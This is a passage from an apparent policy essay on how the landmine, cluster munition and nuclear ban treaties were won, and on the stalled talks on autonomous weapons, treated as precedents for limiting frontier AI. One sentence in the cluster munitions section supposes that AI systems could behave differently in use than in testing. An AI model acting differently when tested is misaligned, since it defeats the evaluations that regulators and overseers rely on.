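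The United States decided only in August to take full part. It wanted to keep using mines in Korea, to keep an anti-tank system that scattered anti-personnel mines among the anti-tank ones, to be able to withdraw from the treaty if attacked, and to have a long delay before the treaty took effect. To keep the anti-tank system, American negotiators proposed counting its anti-personnel mines as devices that protect the anti-tank mines from tampering. Another negotiator compared this to "painting the word 'dog' on the side of a cow". President Clinton explained afterwards that 37,000 American troops and their South Korean allies faced a North Korean army of a million a short distance from Seoul, and that mines would slow an attack. He also thought it unfair that the treaty permitted other countries' anti-tank systems but not the American one.

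Australia, Germany and Spain were willing to meet some of the American requests, but most other participants were not. Delegates pointed out that concessions to the United States would still not bring in Russia or China. The United States withdrew from the talks when it saw that it would lose a vote.

Before that, Canada's prime minister, Jean Chrétien, had telephoned Clinton late one night about a compromise in which the United States would drop every demand except the long delay. The ICBL and the firmest pro-ban governments denounced the idea. Canada, the ban's champion, was thus more willing to bargain at the critical moment than some of the states it had recruited. If Canada had been negotiating for everyone, the treaty might well have contained a long delay for the United States. It contains no such delay in large part because of the voting rule and the African states.

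The treaty forbids members to use, make, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines "under any circumstances", and it allows no reservations. Members have four years to destroy their stocks and ten to clear their minefields, with extensions where clearance proves too slow. The treaty does not cover anti-tank mines. Wurst thought many governments would have dropped out if it had, so the drafters did give up some strictness to gain more members.

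In September, estimates of how many governments would sign ran from 70 to more than 100. Three weeks after the talks, the ICBL and its coordinator, Jody Williams, won the Nobel Peace Prize. A speaker for Human Rights Watch (2011) credited the prize with raising the number from the 89 states that had adopted the text to the 122 that signed. He was a campaigner in the process, and some of the increase would probably have happened anyway, since observers at Oslo could also sign and at least one said privately that it was close to doing so. The death of Diana, Princess of Wales, who had campaigned against mines, came the day before the Oslo talks opened and brought them far more press attention. A new Labour government had taken office in Britain that spring and took an active part in the negotiations. Canada did not bring about any of these events, and a second attempt with the same sponsor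 and rules might have had to proceed without them.

### Why Canada acted, and who acted before it

Canada had committed itself to the cause in 1995 under an earlier foreign minister, André Ouellet, according to its government's speech at the signing (reproduced by the Acronym Institute). Axworthy added the deadline. It suited his wider policy of "human security", the idea that foreign policy should protect individual people as well as states, and a minister with such a policy needs concrete results. *The Ottawa Process* describes the decision as taken "with one eye on future glory and the other on practicality". Axworthy said in September 1997 that he had taken a risk, because if only thirty governments had come back to sign, he would have embarrassed himself and perhaps discredited the idea of a ban.

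Canadian officials had called the October conference, and they worked closely with campaigners. Robert Lawson of the foreign ministry told Wurst that bringing NGOs into the negotiations broke many of the rules of diplomacy. Canada, like Australia, Austria and the Netherlands, put an NGO representative on its own delegation in Oslo. Canadian NGOs had reason to think of the treaty as partly theirs, and Mines Action Canada's *Canada made history* credits civil society with bringing survivors and affected communities into the talks. But a minister who already wants a treaty will welcome groups that want the same one, so this closeness doesn't show who persuaded whom.

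It also helped that Canada would give up very little. When campaigners asked why Norway could not be among the first to support a ban, Jan Egeland, then state secretary at Norway's foreign ministry, replied that Canada and Belgium bordered only NATO allies, while Norway bordered Russia.

Norway banned mines anyway, and it is easier to trace who persuaded whom there. From 1992, the foreign ministry had paid Norwegian People's Aid to clear mines in Cambodia. The group's staff, some of them former soldiers with no strong views on the weapon, saw what mines did to villagers and came home wanting to stop their use. In late 1994 they helped launch a national campaign. Egeland, who had encouraged the Cambodian project and found the money for it, now had to argue in public that a ban was unrealistic. In February 1995 the foreign minister, Bjørn Tore Godal, told parliament that a ban would not get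 enough support abroad.

The campaigners then lobbied the governing Labour Party, with which Norwegian People's Aid had old ties through the trade unions. They had little success at the party's national conference, where the defence minister shut down the discussion, so they turned to its youth wing and county branches. They also circulated a study written for the American defence department, which concluded, using evidence from Vietnam, that mines had done more harm than good to the soldiers who used them. One influential county branch changed its position and others followed. The government gave way on 15 May 1995, and parliament passed a national ban without opposition a month later. Only Belgium had passed one earlier.

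Canada joined a movement that was already growing, and other governments later did much of the work too. Austria wrote the drafts, Belgium held the Brussels conference, Norway hosted the decisive conference and wrote its rules, and South Africa chaired it. Canada added a date and a place to sign, and a willingness to go ahead without the United States. It easily passes the first four parts of the five-part test for a champion, because it named the rule, convened the talks, assembled a core group and ratified the treaty on the day it signed. It also passes the fifth, persistence, though Chrétien's telephone call means it does so more narrowly than the usual story suggests.

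### Would Canada have done this for another weapon?

There is still a good case that the issue matters most, since Axworthy could make his offer only because campaigners had spent years making it attractive. The ICBL had been active since 1991, and its members ran clinics, cleared fields and worked with refugees, so they knew more about the effects of mines than most defence ministries did. Nobel Prize's *The International Campaign to Ban Landmines* stresses that their demand for a ban came from this fieldwork. At a conference they held in Cambodia in June 1995, a loud bang interrupted the delegates every 22 minutes, once for each new mine injury somewhere in the world. A South African delegate said he could not concentrate on the politics because each explosion made him picture an injured child.

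It is hard to imagine doing the same for a less visible harm. Mines also suited a campaign in other ways. *The Ottawa Process*, an activist's account by Faure-Brac, lists the focus on a single weapon, the simple message and the fact that mines were vital neither to armies nor to the economy. The treaty's preamble rests on the old principle that soldiers must distinguish civilians from combatants, an example of what Price calls grafting. (The United States and Britain tried to keep that wording out.) Some scholars go further than Faure-Brac and claim that states ban only weapons they no longer need. Whether or not that's true, a foreign minister looking for a success in 1996 would have found few weapons as promising to ban.

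I don't think this reply can explain the timing, or why the second negotiation went so much further than the first. Mines were already injuring civilians in the 1980s, when many armies considered them as ordinary as bullets. Faure-Brac also lists their wide use and large stockpiles among the campaign's disadvantages. The delegates who approved the amended protocol in May 1996 had access to the same facts about mines. By then, more than 40 governments wanted a ban but had no forum in which they could agree on one.

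I think the issue was the main reason those 40 governments joined, and that the sponsor and the forum turned their support into a strict treaty. It's less clear that the sponsor had to be Canada. Norway or Austria might have tried something similar a year or two later, and Norway did lead such a process on cluster munitions a decade later. A different weapon would have changed the odds more than a different sponsor would. But with no sponsor at all, the pro-ban governments would probably have spent 1997 waiting for the Conference on Disarmament, which has never produced a landmine treaty.

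### The countries that have left

Russia, China and the United States have stayed outside the ban. For most of its history, their absence seemed only to limit its reach. Its survival began to seem threatened in 2025, when five members gave notice that they would leave. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left on 27 December 2025, Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February 2026.

All five border Russia, and all gave much the same reason. *Какие страны вышли из конвенции по противопехотным минам*, from the Russian outlet RBC, quotes Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, as saying that his country faced no immediate military threat but had a long border with a state outside the treaty and had seen how Russia was waging war. Finland promised not to use the mines in peacetime. *Från umbärlig till nödvändig*, a study by Sweden's defence research agency, FOI, attributes Finland's decision mainly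 to new assessments of Russian strategy and tactics after the war in Ukraine. It also mentions political changes in Finland and the United States, and Finland's demographic and economic conditions.

Finland attended the Oslo talks as an observer, ended them with what Velin called "a flat no", and joined the treaty only in 2012. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania were also observers. Of the five countries that have left the treaty, only Poland was a full participant in the negotiations. This fits the worry that when willing governments make a treaty among themselves, those that join later to protect their reputation or under pressure from friendly governments may have weaker reasons to stay. The evidence is only suggestive, because there are just five cases and these are also the countries most afraid of Russia.

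The departures also have practical consequences. Lithuania plans to spend hundreds of millions of euros on mines, according to UNN's *Finland officially withdrew from the Ottawa Convention*, and Overton (2026) warns in *Finland’s plan to acquire one million landmines threatens to reverse decades* that the Finnish programme endangers civilians. Stubb's argument is close to the one Clinton made about Korea in 1997. The Oslo negotiators could refuse Clinton because few of their countries had an army like North Korea's across the border, but by 2025 several members thought they faced a similar threat.

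Still, the five countries that left are a small share of the treaty's members, and Norway, which also borders Russia, stayed. The ban may also have saved many lives. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) reports that monitors counted at least 6,929 people killed or injured by mines and other leftover explosives in 2025, the highest figure since 2020 but far below the 26,000 a year of the mid-1990s. The comparison is rough because the recent figure includes only recorded casualties and will miss some. Mine clearance and the end of several wars must also account for part of the fall.

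Ukraine was a member when Russia invaded, and in 2025 it declared the treaty "suspended" for the duration of the war. Canada, the UN and legal experts say the treaty does not allow suspension. Under its withdrawal clause, a member can leave six months after giving notice, but a member that is at war when the six months end remains bound until the war is over. The drafters wanted the ban to hold in wartime, when armies would most want to lay mines. The UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, made a similar point about the five departures, arguing that governments badly undermine the laws of war if they follow them in peacetime and drop them when they feel threatened. But the withdrawal clause also gives any government that expects to be attacked a reason to leave while it is still at peace.

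## Norway: leading on cluster munitions, stepping back on nuclear weapons

A cluster munition is a bomb, shell or rocket that opens in the air and scatters dozens or hundreds of small explosives, called bomblets, over an area that can be as large as a football field. Many bomblets fail to explode when they land and, like landmines, can kill or maim people long after the attack.

In 2006 Norway moved negotiations on cluster munitions out of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), as Canada had done with landmines, and two years later it had a treaty banning them. In 2013 it hosted a conference on the human effects of nuclear weapons, which began the diplomacy that led to a nuclear ban treaty. But other governments led that work to completion, and Norway has never joined the treaty. The same foreign ministry handled both issues, so the reason for the difference must lie in the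 weapons, in Norwegian politics or in Norway's alliances.

### A sponsor with cluster shells of its own

Norway was an awkward candidate to lead a ban on cluster munitions because it belongs to NATO, borders Russia and depends on allies to help defend it. During the Cold War, NATO saw these weapons as a defence against larger Soviet-bloc armies. *Unacceptable Harm*, Borrie's (2009) history of the treaty, describes how Norwegian policy changed. Borrie attended the negotiations and Norway's government paid for the book, so he may be generous about the government's motives, but he reports the Norwegian army's embarrassments in detail.

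In June 2001 the Norwegian parliament asked the government to support international efforts that might lead to a ban on cluster munitions. Not much followed until October 2002, when two F-16s on a NATO exercise each dropped a cluster bomb on a test range at Hjerkinn, in one of the most scenic parts of the country. One bomb missed its target by about 300 metres and the other by 400. The defence minister hadn't known about the exercise. The armed forces soon scrapped their old air-dropped cluster bombs, but they kept 53,000 artillery shells that they called "cargo ammunition". They maintained these were not cluster munitions, partly because the bomblets had a self-destruct device and supposedly failed less than 1 per cent of the time.

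The government's investment policy made this position harder to defend. In June 2005 the ethics council of Norway's oil fund recommended selling the fund's shares in companies that made key parts for cluster weapons. The government agreed, even though its army still stored cluster weapons.

A coalition of three centre-left parties won the election that September and promised to work for an international ban. Its foreign minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, had run the Norwegian Red Cross, where a colleague, Grethe Østern, and lawyers from the ICRC had taught him about the weapon. Østern moved to Norwegian People's Aid in early 2006. She and a television journalist, Tormod Strand, then showed that the "cargo ammunition" did consist of cluster shells. Much of it carried the M85, an Israeli-made bomblet that British forces had fired in Iraq. On 13 June 2006 the defence minister announced a moratorium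 on using the shells until the army had tested them again.

The tests took place at Hjerkinn in September, in perfect conditions. Of 9,408 bomblets from 192 shells, 104 (1.11 per cent) failed to explode, just over the government's limit. By then Israel had fired huge numbers of bomblets, including the M85, into southern Lebanon in the last days of its war with Hezbollah. *Humanitarian Arms Control I*, a course text by Petrova, a political scientist who has studied the cluster campaign for nearly two decades, cites a 2007 report that put the M85's failure rate there close to 10 per cent. Østern wrote that report with two others, one of them a Norwegian defence scientist. One hundred of the Norwegian shells would leave about 54 live bomblets on the ground at the test rate and nearly 500 at the Lebanese rate.

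This undermined the idea that governments could solve the problem by requiring a low failure rate. A limit on frontier AI that exempted systems that passed a test would have the same weakness if those systems behaved differently in use than in testing.

Belgium had banned the weapon first. Its lower house passed the law in February 2006 by 112 votes to 2, with 22 abstentions, despite lobbying by an arms company and protests by its workers. A second law then exempted some anti-tank weapons. But Belgian diplomats seemed embarrassed by the ban when it came up at the CCW, and Belgium did not join the core group that Norway later formed. Belgium passes the fourth part of the five-part test for a champion, accepting the rule at home, but little else. Petrova (2008) describes both countries as leaders with different roles, which seems fair. Other governments could not sign Belgium's law as they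 could a treaty, but it helped persuade Norwegian officials that they had to act on their government's promise.

### Out of Geneva again

In 2003 the members of the CCW agreed on a protocol that covered unexploded weapons in general but had no specific rules on cluster munitions. At the end of 2005, after two years of negotiation, China and Russia rejected a proposal on anti-vehicle mines. Supporters of a ban on cluster munitions could see that it would probably fail in the CCW too.

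Norwegian officials disagreed about whether to leave. Some regarded the landmine treaty as a good model, while others, whom Borrie calls Atlanticists, worried about the effect on relations with the United States. In March 2006 the government set up a special project under Steffen Kongstad, a diplomat who had worked on the landmine treaty, and Støre firmly backed it. Kongstad thought the NGOs working on cluster munitions were weaker internationally than the landmine campaigners had been, and he was not sure how many governments would follow.

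In November 2006, states at the CCW's review conference failed to agree even to start negotiating a binding treaty, and Norway announced that it would hold its own negotiations. It worked with a small core group of Austria, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and, at first, Peru. In February 2007, 46 governments endorsed the Oslo Declaration, promising to conclude a treaty by 2008 that would prohibit cluster munitions "that cause unacceptable harm to civilians". Conferences followed in Lima, Vienna and Wellington before the final negotiation in Dublin.

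In *Naming and Praising in Humanitarian Norm Development*, Petrova counted the states that supported each ban at comparable points. For the months before Canada's announcement, she counted only states that wanted an immediate ban on landmines, which may be why her figure is lower than Maslen and Herby's.

| Point in the process | Landmines | Cluster munitions |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor announces its own talks | 29 to 34 (April 1996) | 30 (November 2006) |
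| First conference | 50 (October 1996) | 46 (February 2007) |
| Declaration before the final negotiation | 97 (June 1997) | 82 (February 2008) |
| Signing | 122 (December 1997) | 94 (December 2008) |
| New signatures in the next 12 months | 8 | 10 |

On 30 May 2008, 107 governments adopted the treaty in Dublin. It bans the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of cluster munitions, and gives members eight years to destroy their stocks and ten to clear their land, with possible extensions. It permits a few advanced anti-tank weapons that meet all five of its conditions. For example, each weapon must contain fewer than ten submunitions, and each submunition must weigh more than four kilograms and aim at a single target. Norway's shells held about 49 bomblets each, so they did not qualify. Norway ratified the treaty on the day it signed.

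Norway therefore meets all five parts of the test, though it had only a moratorium at home when it convened the first conference. It also backed the campaign before it was winning, as one of only eight states that had shown support for an international instrument on cluster munitions by September 2006. The coalition made its promise before the war in Lebanon, so public anger about the war cannot explain the promise, although that anger made the promise easier to keep.

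Cluster munitions were also a harder target for campaigners than landmines. Petrova notes that armies valued them more and that the humanitarian problem was smaller. Campaigners had considered both weapons in the early 1990s and chosen to concentrate on landmines. The later campaign still got its treaty in about the same time, with a smaller core group. This is good evidence that the method matters, because the campaign should have struggled if the issue's attributes alone settled the outcome. The attributes may still have affected how many governments joined, since the cluster munitions treaty had 28 fewer signatures. The later campaign also had the landmine treaty as a precedent to copy, and might not have succeeded if it had come first.

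### Britain gives up its weapons

Britain had recently used cluster munitions when it took part in the talks. In March 2005 its officials had told the CCW that no more than 1 per cent of its M85 bomblets would fail. British tests later that year, on the Norwegian range at Hjerkinn, found that 2.3 per cent failed, according to results the NGO Landmine Action obtained through a freedom of information request. Australia, France, the Netherlands and Britain had all strongly supported the landmine ban, but in these talks they wanted to prohibit only older cluster munitions with high failure rates. They held this position almost until the end.

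Petrova explains their eventual change of position as "rhetorical entrapment", in which a government publicly commits to a principle and later can't reject the consequences without contradicting itself. The Oslo Declaration was easy for Britain to endorse because it did not say which cluster munitions caused unacceptable harm. British officials could assume it referred to other countries' weapons, or to their own oldest ones.

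The organisers then started from the claim that cluster munitions as a class caused unacceptable harm, so any government that wanted to keep a particular model had to show why that model was different. In the CCW, the states that wanted a new rule had been the ones who had to justify it.

Britain's best argument relied on the self-destruct device, which was meant to reduce the number of duds, but evidence from Lebanon refuted it. Campaigners also emphasised the danger to civilians during an attack, when the bomblets spread over a wide area. Reducing the number of duds does not lessen this danger, because even a bomblet that works perfectly can land on a house.

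During the Wellington conference, the Cluster Munition Coalition, the NGO alliance behind the ban, issued a press release accusing nine governments of trying to weaken the draft to benefit the United States. Such accusations are more damaging to a government that has already promised to protect civilians from the weapon. In May 2008, during the Dublin talks, the British prime minister, Gordon Brown, announced that Britain would give up all its cluster munitions, and the remaining resistance soon collapsed.

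In the title of a 2016 article on the case, Petrova describes Britain as turning "From Spoiler into Champion". By the stricter definition used here, Britain became a supporter rather than a champion, because it neither proposed the ban nor convened the talks. The change was still remarkable, because Britain, France and the Netherlands accepted a treaty that banned every cluster munition they owned, including some recent purchases.

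Entrapment explains well how these governments lost the argument, but it probably doesn't fully explain why they signed. They also gained an important provision, Article 21, which lets members' armed forces join operations with allies who are outside the treaty and may use cluster munitions. NGOs disliked the clause, but it let Britain give up the weapon without having to worry about every joint operation with the Americans, its most important military partner.

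A government can take part in such a process and still stay out of the treaty, as Finland did when it joined in adopting the text in Dublin but never signed. Public commitments may therefore have most influence on a government that can honour them without endangering its security, and Finland, with its long Russian border, thought it could not. The theory also explains little about the United States, Russia or China, which never made the commitment. Wary governments have a reason not to join a process that makes it hard to back out.

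### Leading where the great powers refuse

In *Naming and Praising in Humanitarian Norm Development*, Petrova (2019) argues that an international norm can spread because a great power opposes it. Most accounts say that norms spread because a great power supports them, or despite a great power's opposition.

When the United States refuses to support a humanitarian ban, other governments have a chance to look better than a superpower. If it led the campaign, most of them could only follow. Petrova thinks that early in a norm's spread, governments adopt it more because they want to be seen leading than because they imitate similar states or fear criticism. Campaigners can encourage this by publicly crediting a government with leadership, which she calls "naming and praising" and which gives other governments a reason to compete for the same credit.

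Petrova's related conference paper, *Status-Seeking and Non-Hegemonic Normative Development*, applies the argument to African and Latin American states. Petrova says that both weapons treaties depended on their support, although scholars often portray these states as slow to accept new norms and treat Canada and the Scandinavian countries as the natural leaders. Petrova also says that African and Latin American governments wanted to show their independence and raise their standing. American opposition gave them someone to contrast themselves with. The Cluster Munition Coalition seems to have understood the appeal. In March 2008, just before an African regional conference in Zambia, it said that a strong African voice was needed, and in September it said that Africa continued to lead the way.

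The idea fits the landmine talks in Oslo, where African states refused the American requests while Canada was still looking for a compromise. It also helps explain why both of these norms took off before reaching the tipping point, which Finnemore and Sikkink put at about a third of states, or 64 today. Petrova finds that each norm took off with about 30 supporters, some 15 per cent of states. The cluster ban had 46 supporters by February 2007 and 65 by May, so it passed Finnemore and Sikkink's threshold within about six months of Norway's announcement.

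The ban itself may have gained support later than those figures suggest. In November 2006 the 30 states asked for an international instrument on cluster munitions, which might have been much weaker than a ban. Even among the 46 states that endorsed the Oslo Declaration, some intended to keep some of their weapons. A count of states that accepted the final definition would start lower and rise later, with a jump at Dublin.

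There is also a more basic problem with crediting great-power opposition, which is that both treaties had a determined sponsor, a deadline, a conference open to willing states and a well-organised NGO campaign. Any of these might explain the speed, even if American opposition contributed nothing. Petrova compares how quickly states ratified these treaties and others, including the Arms Trade Treaty and the statute of the International Criminal Court, but the treaties differ in too many ways for the comparison to establish much. The Arms Trade Treaty does at least show that American support can weaken a treaty.

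Opposition from a great power probably helps a campaign recruit some governments, but it is less likely to help with those that rely on that power for their defence. Zambia won praise and risked little by leading against the United States, whereas some Norwegian officials feared from the first day that doing so would harm the alliance.

### The talks that stayed in Geneva

The CCW continued to discuss cluster munitions throughout the Oslo process and for three years after the signing. The two sets of talks are useful to compare because they concerned the same weapon at the same time, and many of the same diplomats attended both.

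By November 2011 the CCW had a draft protocol much weaker than the treaty. It would have banned cluster munitions made before 1980, allowed many newer ones, and permitted long delays. The United States and other countries with large stockpiles supported it. About fifty governments, including Norway, refused, and the draft failed because the CCW decides by consensus. Five years after Norway left the CCW to negotiate elsewhere, the CCW still had no rule on cluster munitions.

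The forum seems to have made the difference. At Dublin, the negotiators could have voted, as Petrova notes of both treaties, and the participants had agreed in advance that they wanted some kind of ban. The comparison can't separate the effects of these two features. A majority vote among all the CCW's members might have produced something in between.

But the CCW's failure in 2011 is somewhat different evidence from its failure in 2006, when opponents of a strong rule prevented negotiations from starting. In 2011 it was mostly supporters of the strong rule who blocked the weak one, because they feared that it would give new legal cover to weapons they had already banned. Without the treaty, some of them might well have accepted the draft as better than nothing, so Norway's success helped cause the CCW's failure that year.

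Whether they were right depends on what the weaker protocol would have achieved. It could have bound countries that own enormous stocks and show no sign of joining the treaty. But the treaty's supporters could point to its effect on countries that have not joined. Petrova notes that the United States has used cluster munitions only once since 2003, in a 2009 attack in Yemen that it did not acknowledge. A protocol declaring the newer models lawful would have made it easier to use them.

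The treaty had 112 members in September 2024, and they had destroyed 99 per cent of the stocks they had declared, or 1.48 million cluster munitions. The war in Ukraine has tested the treaty badly. Monitors recorded 1,172 new casualties worldwide in 2022, the most since 2010, and 890 of them were from attacks in Ukraine. In 2023 the United States began sending cluster munitions to Ukraine. Petrova points out that the Americans hesitated for more than a year and presented the decision as an exception, which she takes as a sign that the norm against these weapons still has some force. She may be right, but many more such exceptions would leave the norm with little force.

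In March 2025, Lithuania became the first country to leave the Convention on Cluster Munitions. Its parliament had voted to withdraw in July 2024, citing the threat from Russia. Five countries later left the landmine treaty (Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland), but only Lithuania had ever joined the cluster munitions convention. Norway remains a member of both treaties.

### Norway and the nuclear ban

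The nuclear campaign borrowed its approach from the cluster munitions campaign. Its organisers wanted governments to discuss what a nuclear explosion does to people and the environment, and to put less weight on theories of deterrence. In 2010 Norway and Switzerland got a sentence into the final document of the review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main agreement on nuclear weapons. The sentence expressed "deep concern at the catastrophic humanitarian consequences" of using these weapons. In 2012 Støre, who was still foreign minister, announced that Norway would host a conference on those consequences.

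The conference met in Oslo in March 2013 and drew 127 governments. The United States, Russia, China, Britain and France agreed among themselves to stay away. Støre had become health minister by then, so his successor as foreign minister, Espen Barth Eide, hosted the conference. Eide had been deputy defence minister when Norway took up cluster munitions.

The conference's title referred to humanitarian consequences, and Norway did not use the conference to propose a ban on nuclear weapons. Because it named no rule, it fails the first part of the five-part test. In 2006, Norway had said from the outset that it wanted to prohibit cluster munitions, although its wording left room for argument about which ones. On nuclear weapons, it acted as a convener and contributed money and ideas, but it had not yet become a champion when its government changed.

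A coalition led by the Conservatives took office under Erna Solberg in October 2013. Norway attended the two conferences that followed, but it did not endorse Austria's December 2014 pledge to "fill the legal gap" on nuclear weapons. In 2016 it voted in the UN General Assembly against opening negotiations on a ban, and it did not take part in the negotiations.

Other governments quickly took over. Mexico hosted the second conference in February 2014, and Austria hosted the third that December, with 158 governments attending. Mexico and Austria had both been in Norway's core group on cluster munitions, and Petrova says the nuclear initiative drew on partnerships from that time. Ireland, another member of the group, joined Austria, Mexico, Brazil, Nigeria and South Africa in sponsoring the 2016 resolution. In July 2017, 122 states voted for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons.

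Norway's membership of NATO explains more of its retreat on nuclear weapons than its change of government does, although the new ministers were clearly less supportive of the campaign. In 2010 all NATO members, including Norway under its centre-left government, had declared that NATO would remain a nuclear alliance as long as nuclear weapons existed. Before the UN vote in 2016, the United States urged its allies in writing to vote no and to boycott any negotiations. The Netherlands was the only NATO member to take part, after pressure from its parliament, and it cast the single vote against the treaty. No NATO country has joined the treaty since, whichever party was in power.

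By contrast, 24 of NATO's 32 members belong to the cluster munitions treaty, even though the United States opposed it. A NATO member can give up cluster munitions, keep its other weapons and, under article 21 of that treaty, still fight alongside the Americans. The nuclear treaty forbids its members to help or encourage anyone to possess nuclear weapons or threaten to use them, and it has no clause like article 21. It is difficult to see how a government could accept those terms and still rely on American nuclear weapons for its defence.

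The attributes that Keck and Sikkink emphasised do not explain the contrast very well. Nuclear weapons cause terrible bodily harm, and the campaign brought survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki to testify. The causal chain from the government that launches a bomb to the people it kills is about as short as it could be. 122 governments voted for a ban even though the nuclear danger may feel less immediate, since nobody has used the weapon in war since 1945, while cluster munitions injure people every year. The main difference for Norway was that nuclear weapons mattered more to its allies than cluster munitions did.

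When one government drops a cause, another with fewer obligations can take it up, at least if it has the experience and contacts to do so. Austria is outside NATO, and Mexico has no American promise of nuclear protection. But the change of sponsor may have affected which states joined. Norway could approach Britain, France and Germany on cluster munitions as a fellow NATO member giving up its own shells, while Austria had nothing comparable to give up. By September 2024 the nuclear treaty had 70 members, none of which had nuclear weapons or belonged to NATO, though perhaps no sponsor could have persuaded a nuclear-armed state to sign.

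Støre's return to power is another test of the explanation from party politics. He became prime minister of another centre-left government in October 2021. Norway sent an observer to the first meeting of the nuclear treaty's members in June 2022, which irritated some of its allies, but it made clear that it would not join. Russia had invaded Ukraine four months earlier, which made it a bad time for any NATO government to reconsider, so we can't tell what Støre would have done in a calmer year. As foreign minister, he had supported the cluster ban from the first internal project to the signing, and he had helped start a discussion about nuclear weapons that others turned into a treaty. When he took up AI in 2026, he led a country that had once defied the United States over a weapon but had never been willing to give up American protection.

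## Autonomous weapons: many sympathetic governments in a forum that needs consensus

An autonomous weapon, once someone switches it on, picks a target and attacks it without anyone approving the strike. It compares what its sensors detect with a stored description of a target, so the person who activated it may not know what it will hit, or when or where (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?*, 2026). A landmine works in much the same way, except that it stays in place. A drone is not an autonomous weapon if a remote operator decides when it fires, and some autonomous weapons use no AI.

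Despite their nickname, "killer robots", autonomous weapons don't necessarily use frontier AI. A weapon is autonomous if it chooses targets on its own, so a cheap drone with a camera and a simple program could qualify. Frontier AI is defined by its capability, and even the most capable model would not be an autonomous weapon unless somebody connected it to a weapon and let it choose targets. A treaty on autonomous weapons would mostly bind armies, and companies could still train any model they liked. But the campaign for such a treaty is the nearest precedent for limits on frontier AI, because its supporters want to restrict a technology that is still developing, despite opposition from some of the states that lead in it.

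### A launch without victims

The campaign against killer robots began on 23 April 2013, when a human-shaped robot crossed Parliament Square in London handing out bumper stickers. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen find the launch puzzling because the issue had few of the features that scholars associate with successful campaigns. Landmines were killing or maiming thousands of people a year in the 1990s, and anyone could understand what a mine was. Autonomous weapons did not yet fully exist, so campaigners had no survivors to introduce to delegates. They also had trouble stating the case simply. The nickname "killer robots" helped, but it made people think of a walking soldier, although a drone was the more likely weapon.

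Some respected people in humanitarian disarmament thought autonomous weapons might spare civilians, because they would make fewer mistakes than human soldiers, an argument that is harder to make for landmines. Two other campaigns, on nuclear weapons and on explosive weapons in towns, were already competing for the same money and attention.

It was also unclear whom to blame. One of the main arguments for a treaty is that if a machine chooses the target, the commander, the programmer and the manufacturer can each blame somebody else. This is a good reason to want a rule, but on Keck and Sikkink's theory it also makes a rule harder to get, because it means the causal chain is long.

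Governments can agree to ban a weapon before it has claimed victims. In 1995 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) banned blinding lasers by consensus while the technology was still emerging. But that ban was narrow. It covered a weapon designed to cause one particular injury, which anyone can imagine, and armies could go on using lasers for other purposes. Autonomy, by contrast, is a feature that an army could add to almost any weapon it owns.

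### The expert group in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in the CCW since 2014 and later gave the work to a Group of Governmental Experts. They have mostly argued about whether to start negotiating a treaty. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2022) names India and Russia as the states that had most recently blocked proposals to negotiate, and reports that both tried to keep NGOs out of that year's discussions. Human Rights Watch's *UN: Start Talks on Treaty to Ban 'Killer Robots'* (2025) adds Israel and the United States. Human Rights Watch campaigns for the treaty, so it is not neutral, but press accounts of the 2026 talks also put Russia and the United States among the main opponents.

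The group's last mandate gave it until the end of 2026 to agree on "elements of an instrument", the parts that a treaty or declaration might contain. It did not have to decide whether the instrument would be binding. It finished early on 5 September 2026, after three years of work. The foreign minister of the Netherlands, which had overseen the talks, announced that 128 countries had agreed on the text, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

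The text describes what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon, affirms that complying with international law requires human control and judgement, and restricts systems that cannot comply. But Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) says that Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes to widely supported provisions. The final version covers only the laws of war, while an earlier one covered all international law. It also leaves out ethics and no longer mentions whether a weapon is predictable, reliable, explainable or traceable.

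It also leaves out design and development. This deletion matters for limits on frontier AI because such limits apply to development by definition. Even on weapons, where everyone accepts that some law applies, the objectors would not let the text cover any stage before use.

By the end of that session, 76 states had said they wanted to move to negotiations, including 70 of the CCW's 128 members. Those 70 were a majority of the members, but the two-thirds rule that Norway wrote for the landmine talks would have required 86.

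### Vienna and the General Assembly

In 2022 Human Rights Watch urged governments to negotiate outside the CCW, either in a separate process like those for landmines and cluster munitions or under the UN General Assembly, which had produced the nuclear ban treaty. Governments partly followed this advice. From early 2023 they held regional meetings in Costa Rica, Luxembourg, Trinidad and Tobago, the Philippines and Sierra Leone, most of which issued statements calling for a binding treaty.

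Austria then hosted a conference in Vienna on 29 and 30 April 2024. Human Rights Watch's *Resounding Support for a 'Killer Robots' Treaty* (2024) reports that more than 1,000 people attended and 144 countries took part, about twice as many countries as went to Ottawa in October 1996. Austria's summary of the meeting expressed a "strong commitment to work with urgency" for a legal instrument. Canada had ended the Ottawa conference by inviting everyone back to sign a treaty within fourteen months, but Austria made no such invitation.

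It put more of its effort into the General Assembly, where it has led work on a series of resolutions. Each goes first to the First Committee, which handles disarmament and includes every UN member, and then to the full Assembly. The vote counts below are in the order for, against and abstaining.

| Year | First Committee | Full Assembly | What the resolution sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 | A report on governments' views |
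| 2024 | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 | Talks in New York, open to all states |
| 2025 | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 | Completion of the expert group's elements, with a view to negotiations |
| 2026 | 163–5–9 | None reported by late November | Negotiations on an instrument |

The number of supporters hardly changed as the requests grew stronger, which is a real achievement. But voting for a resolution commits a government to little, as the 1996 landmine resolution showed, and none of these resolutions moved the negotiations out of the CCW. Under the 2024 resolution, 96 countries met in New York in May 2025, but they only held discussions.

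The states that did not support the resolutions changed more. Russia voted no from the start, and its delegate complained in 2023 that the text undermined the CCW, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. The United States neither voted no nor abstained in the committee in 2023 or in the Assembly in 2024. By October 2026 it was voting no, along with Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus, according to Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*. China, which abstained, says it favours a binding instrument once conditions are ripe, a position the French researcher Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde calls calculated ambiguity.

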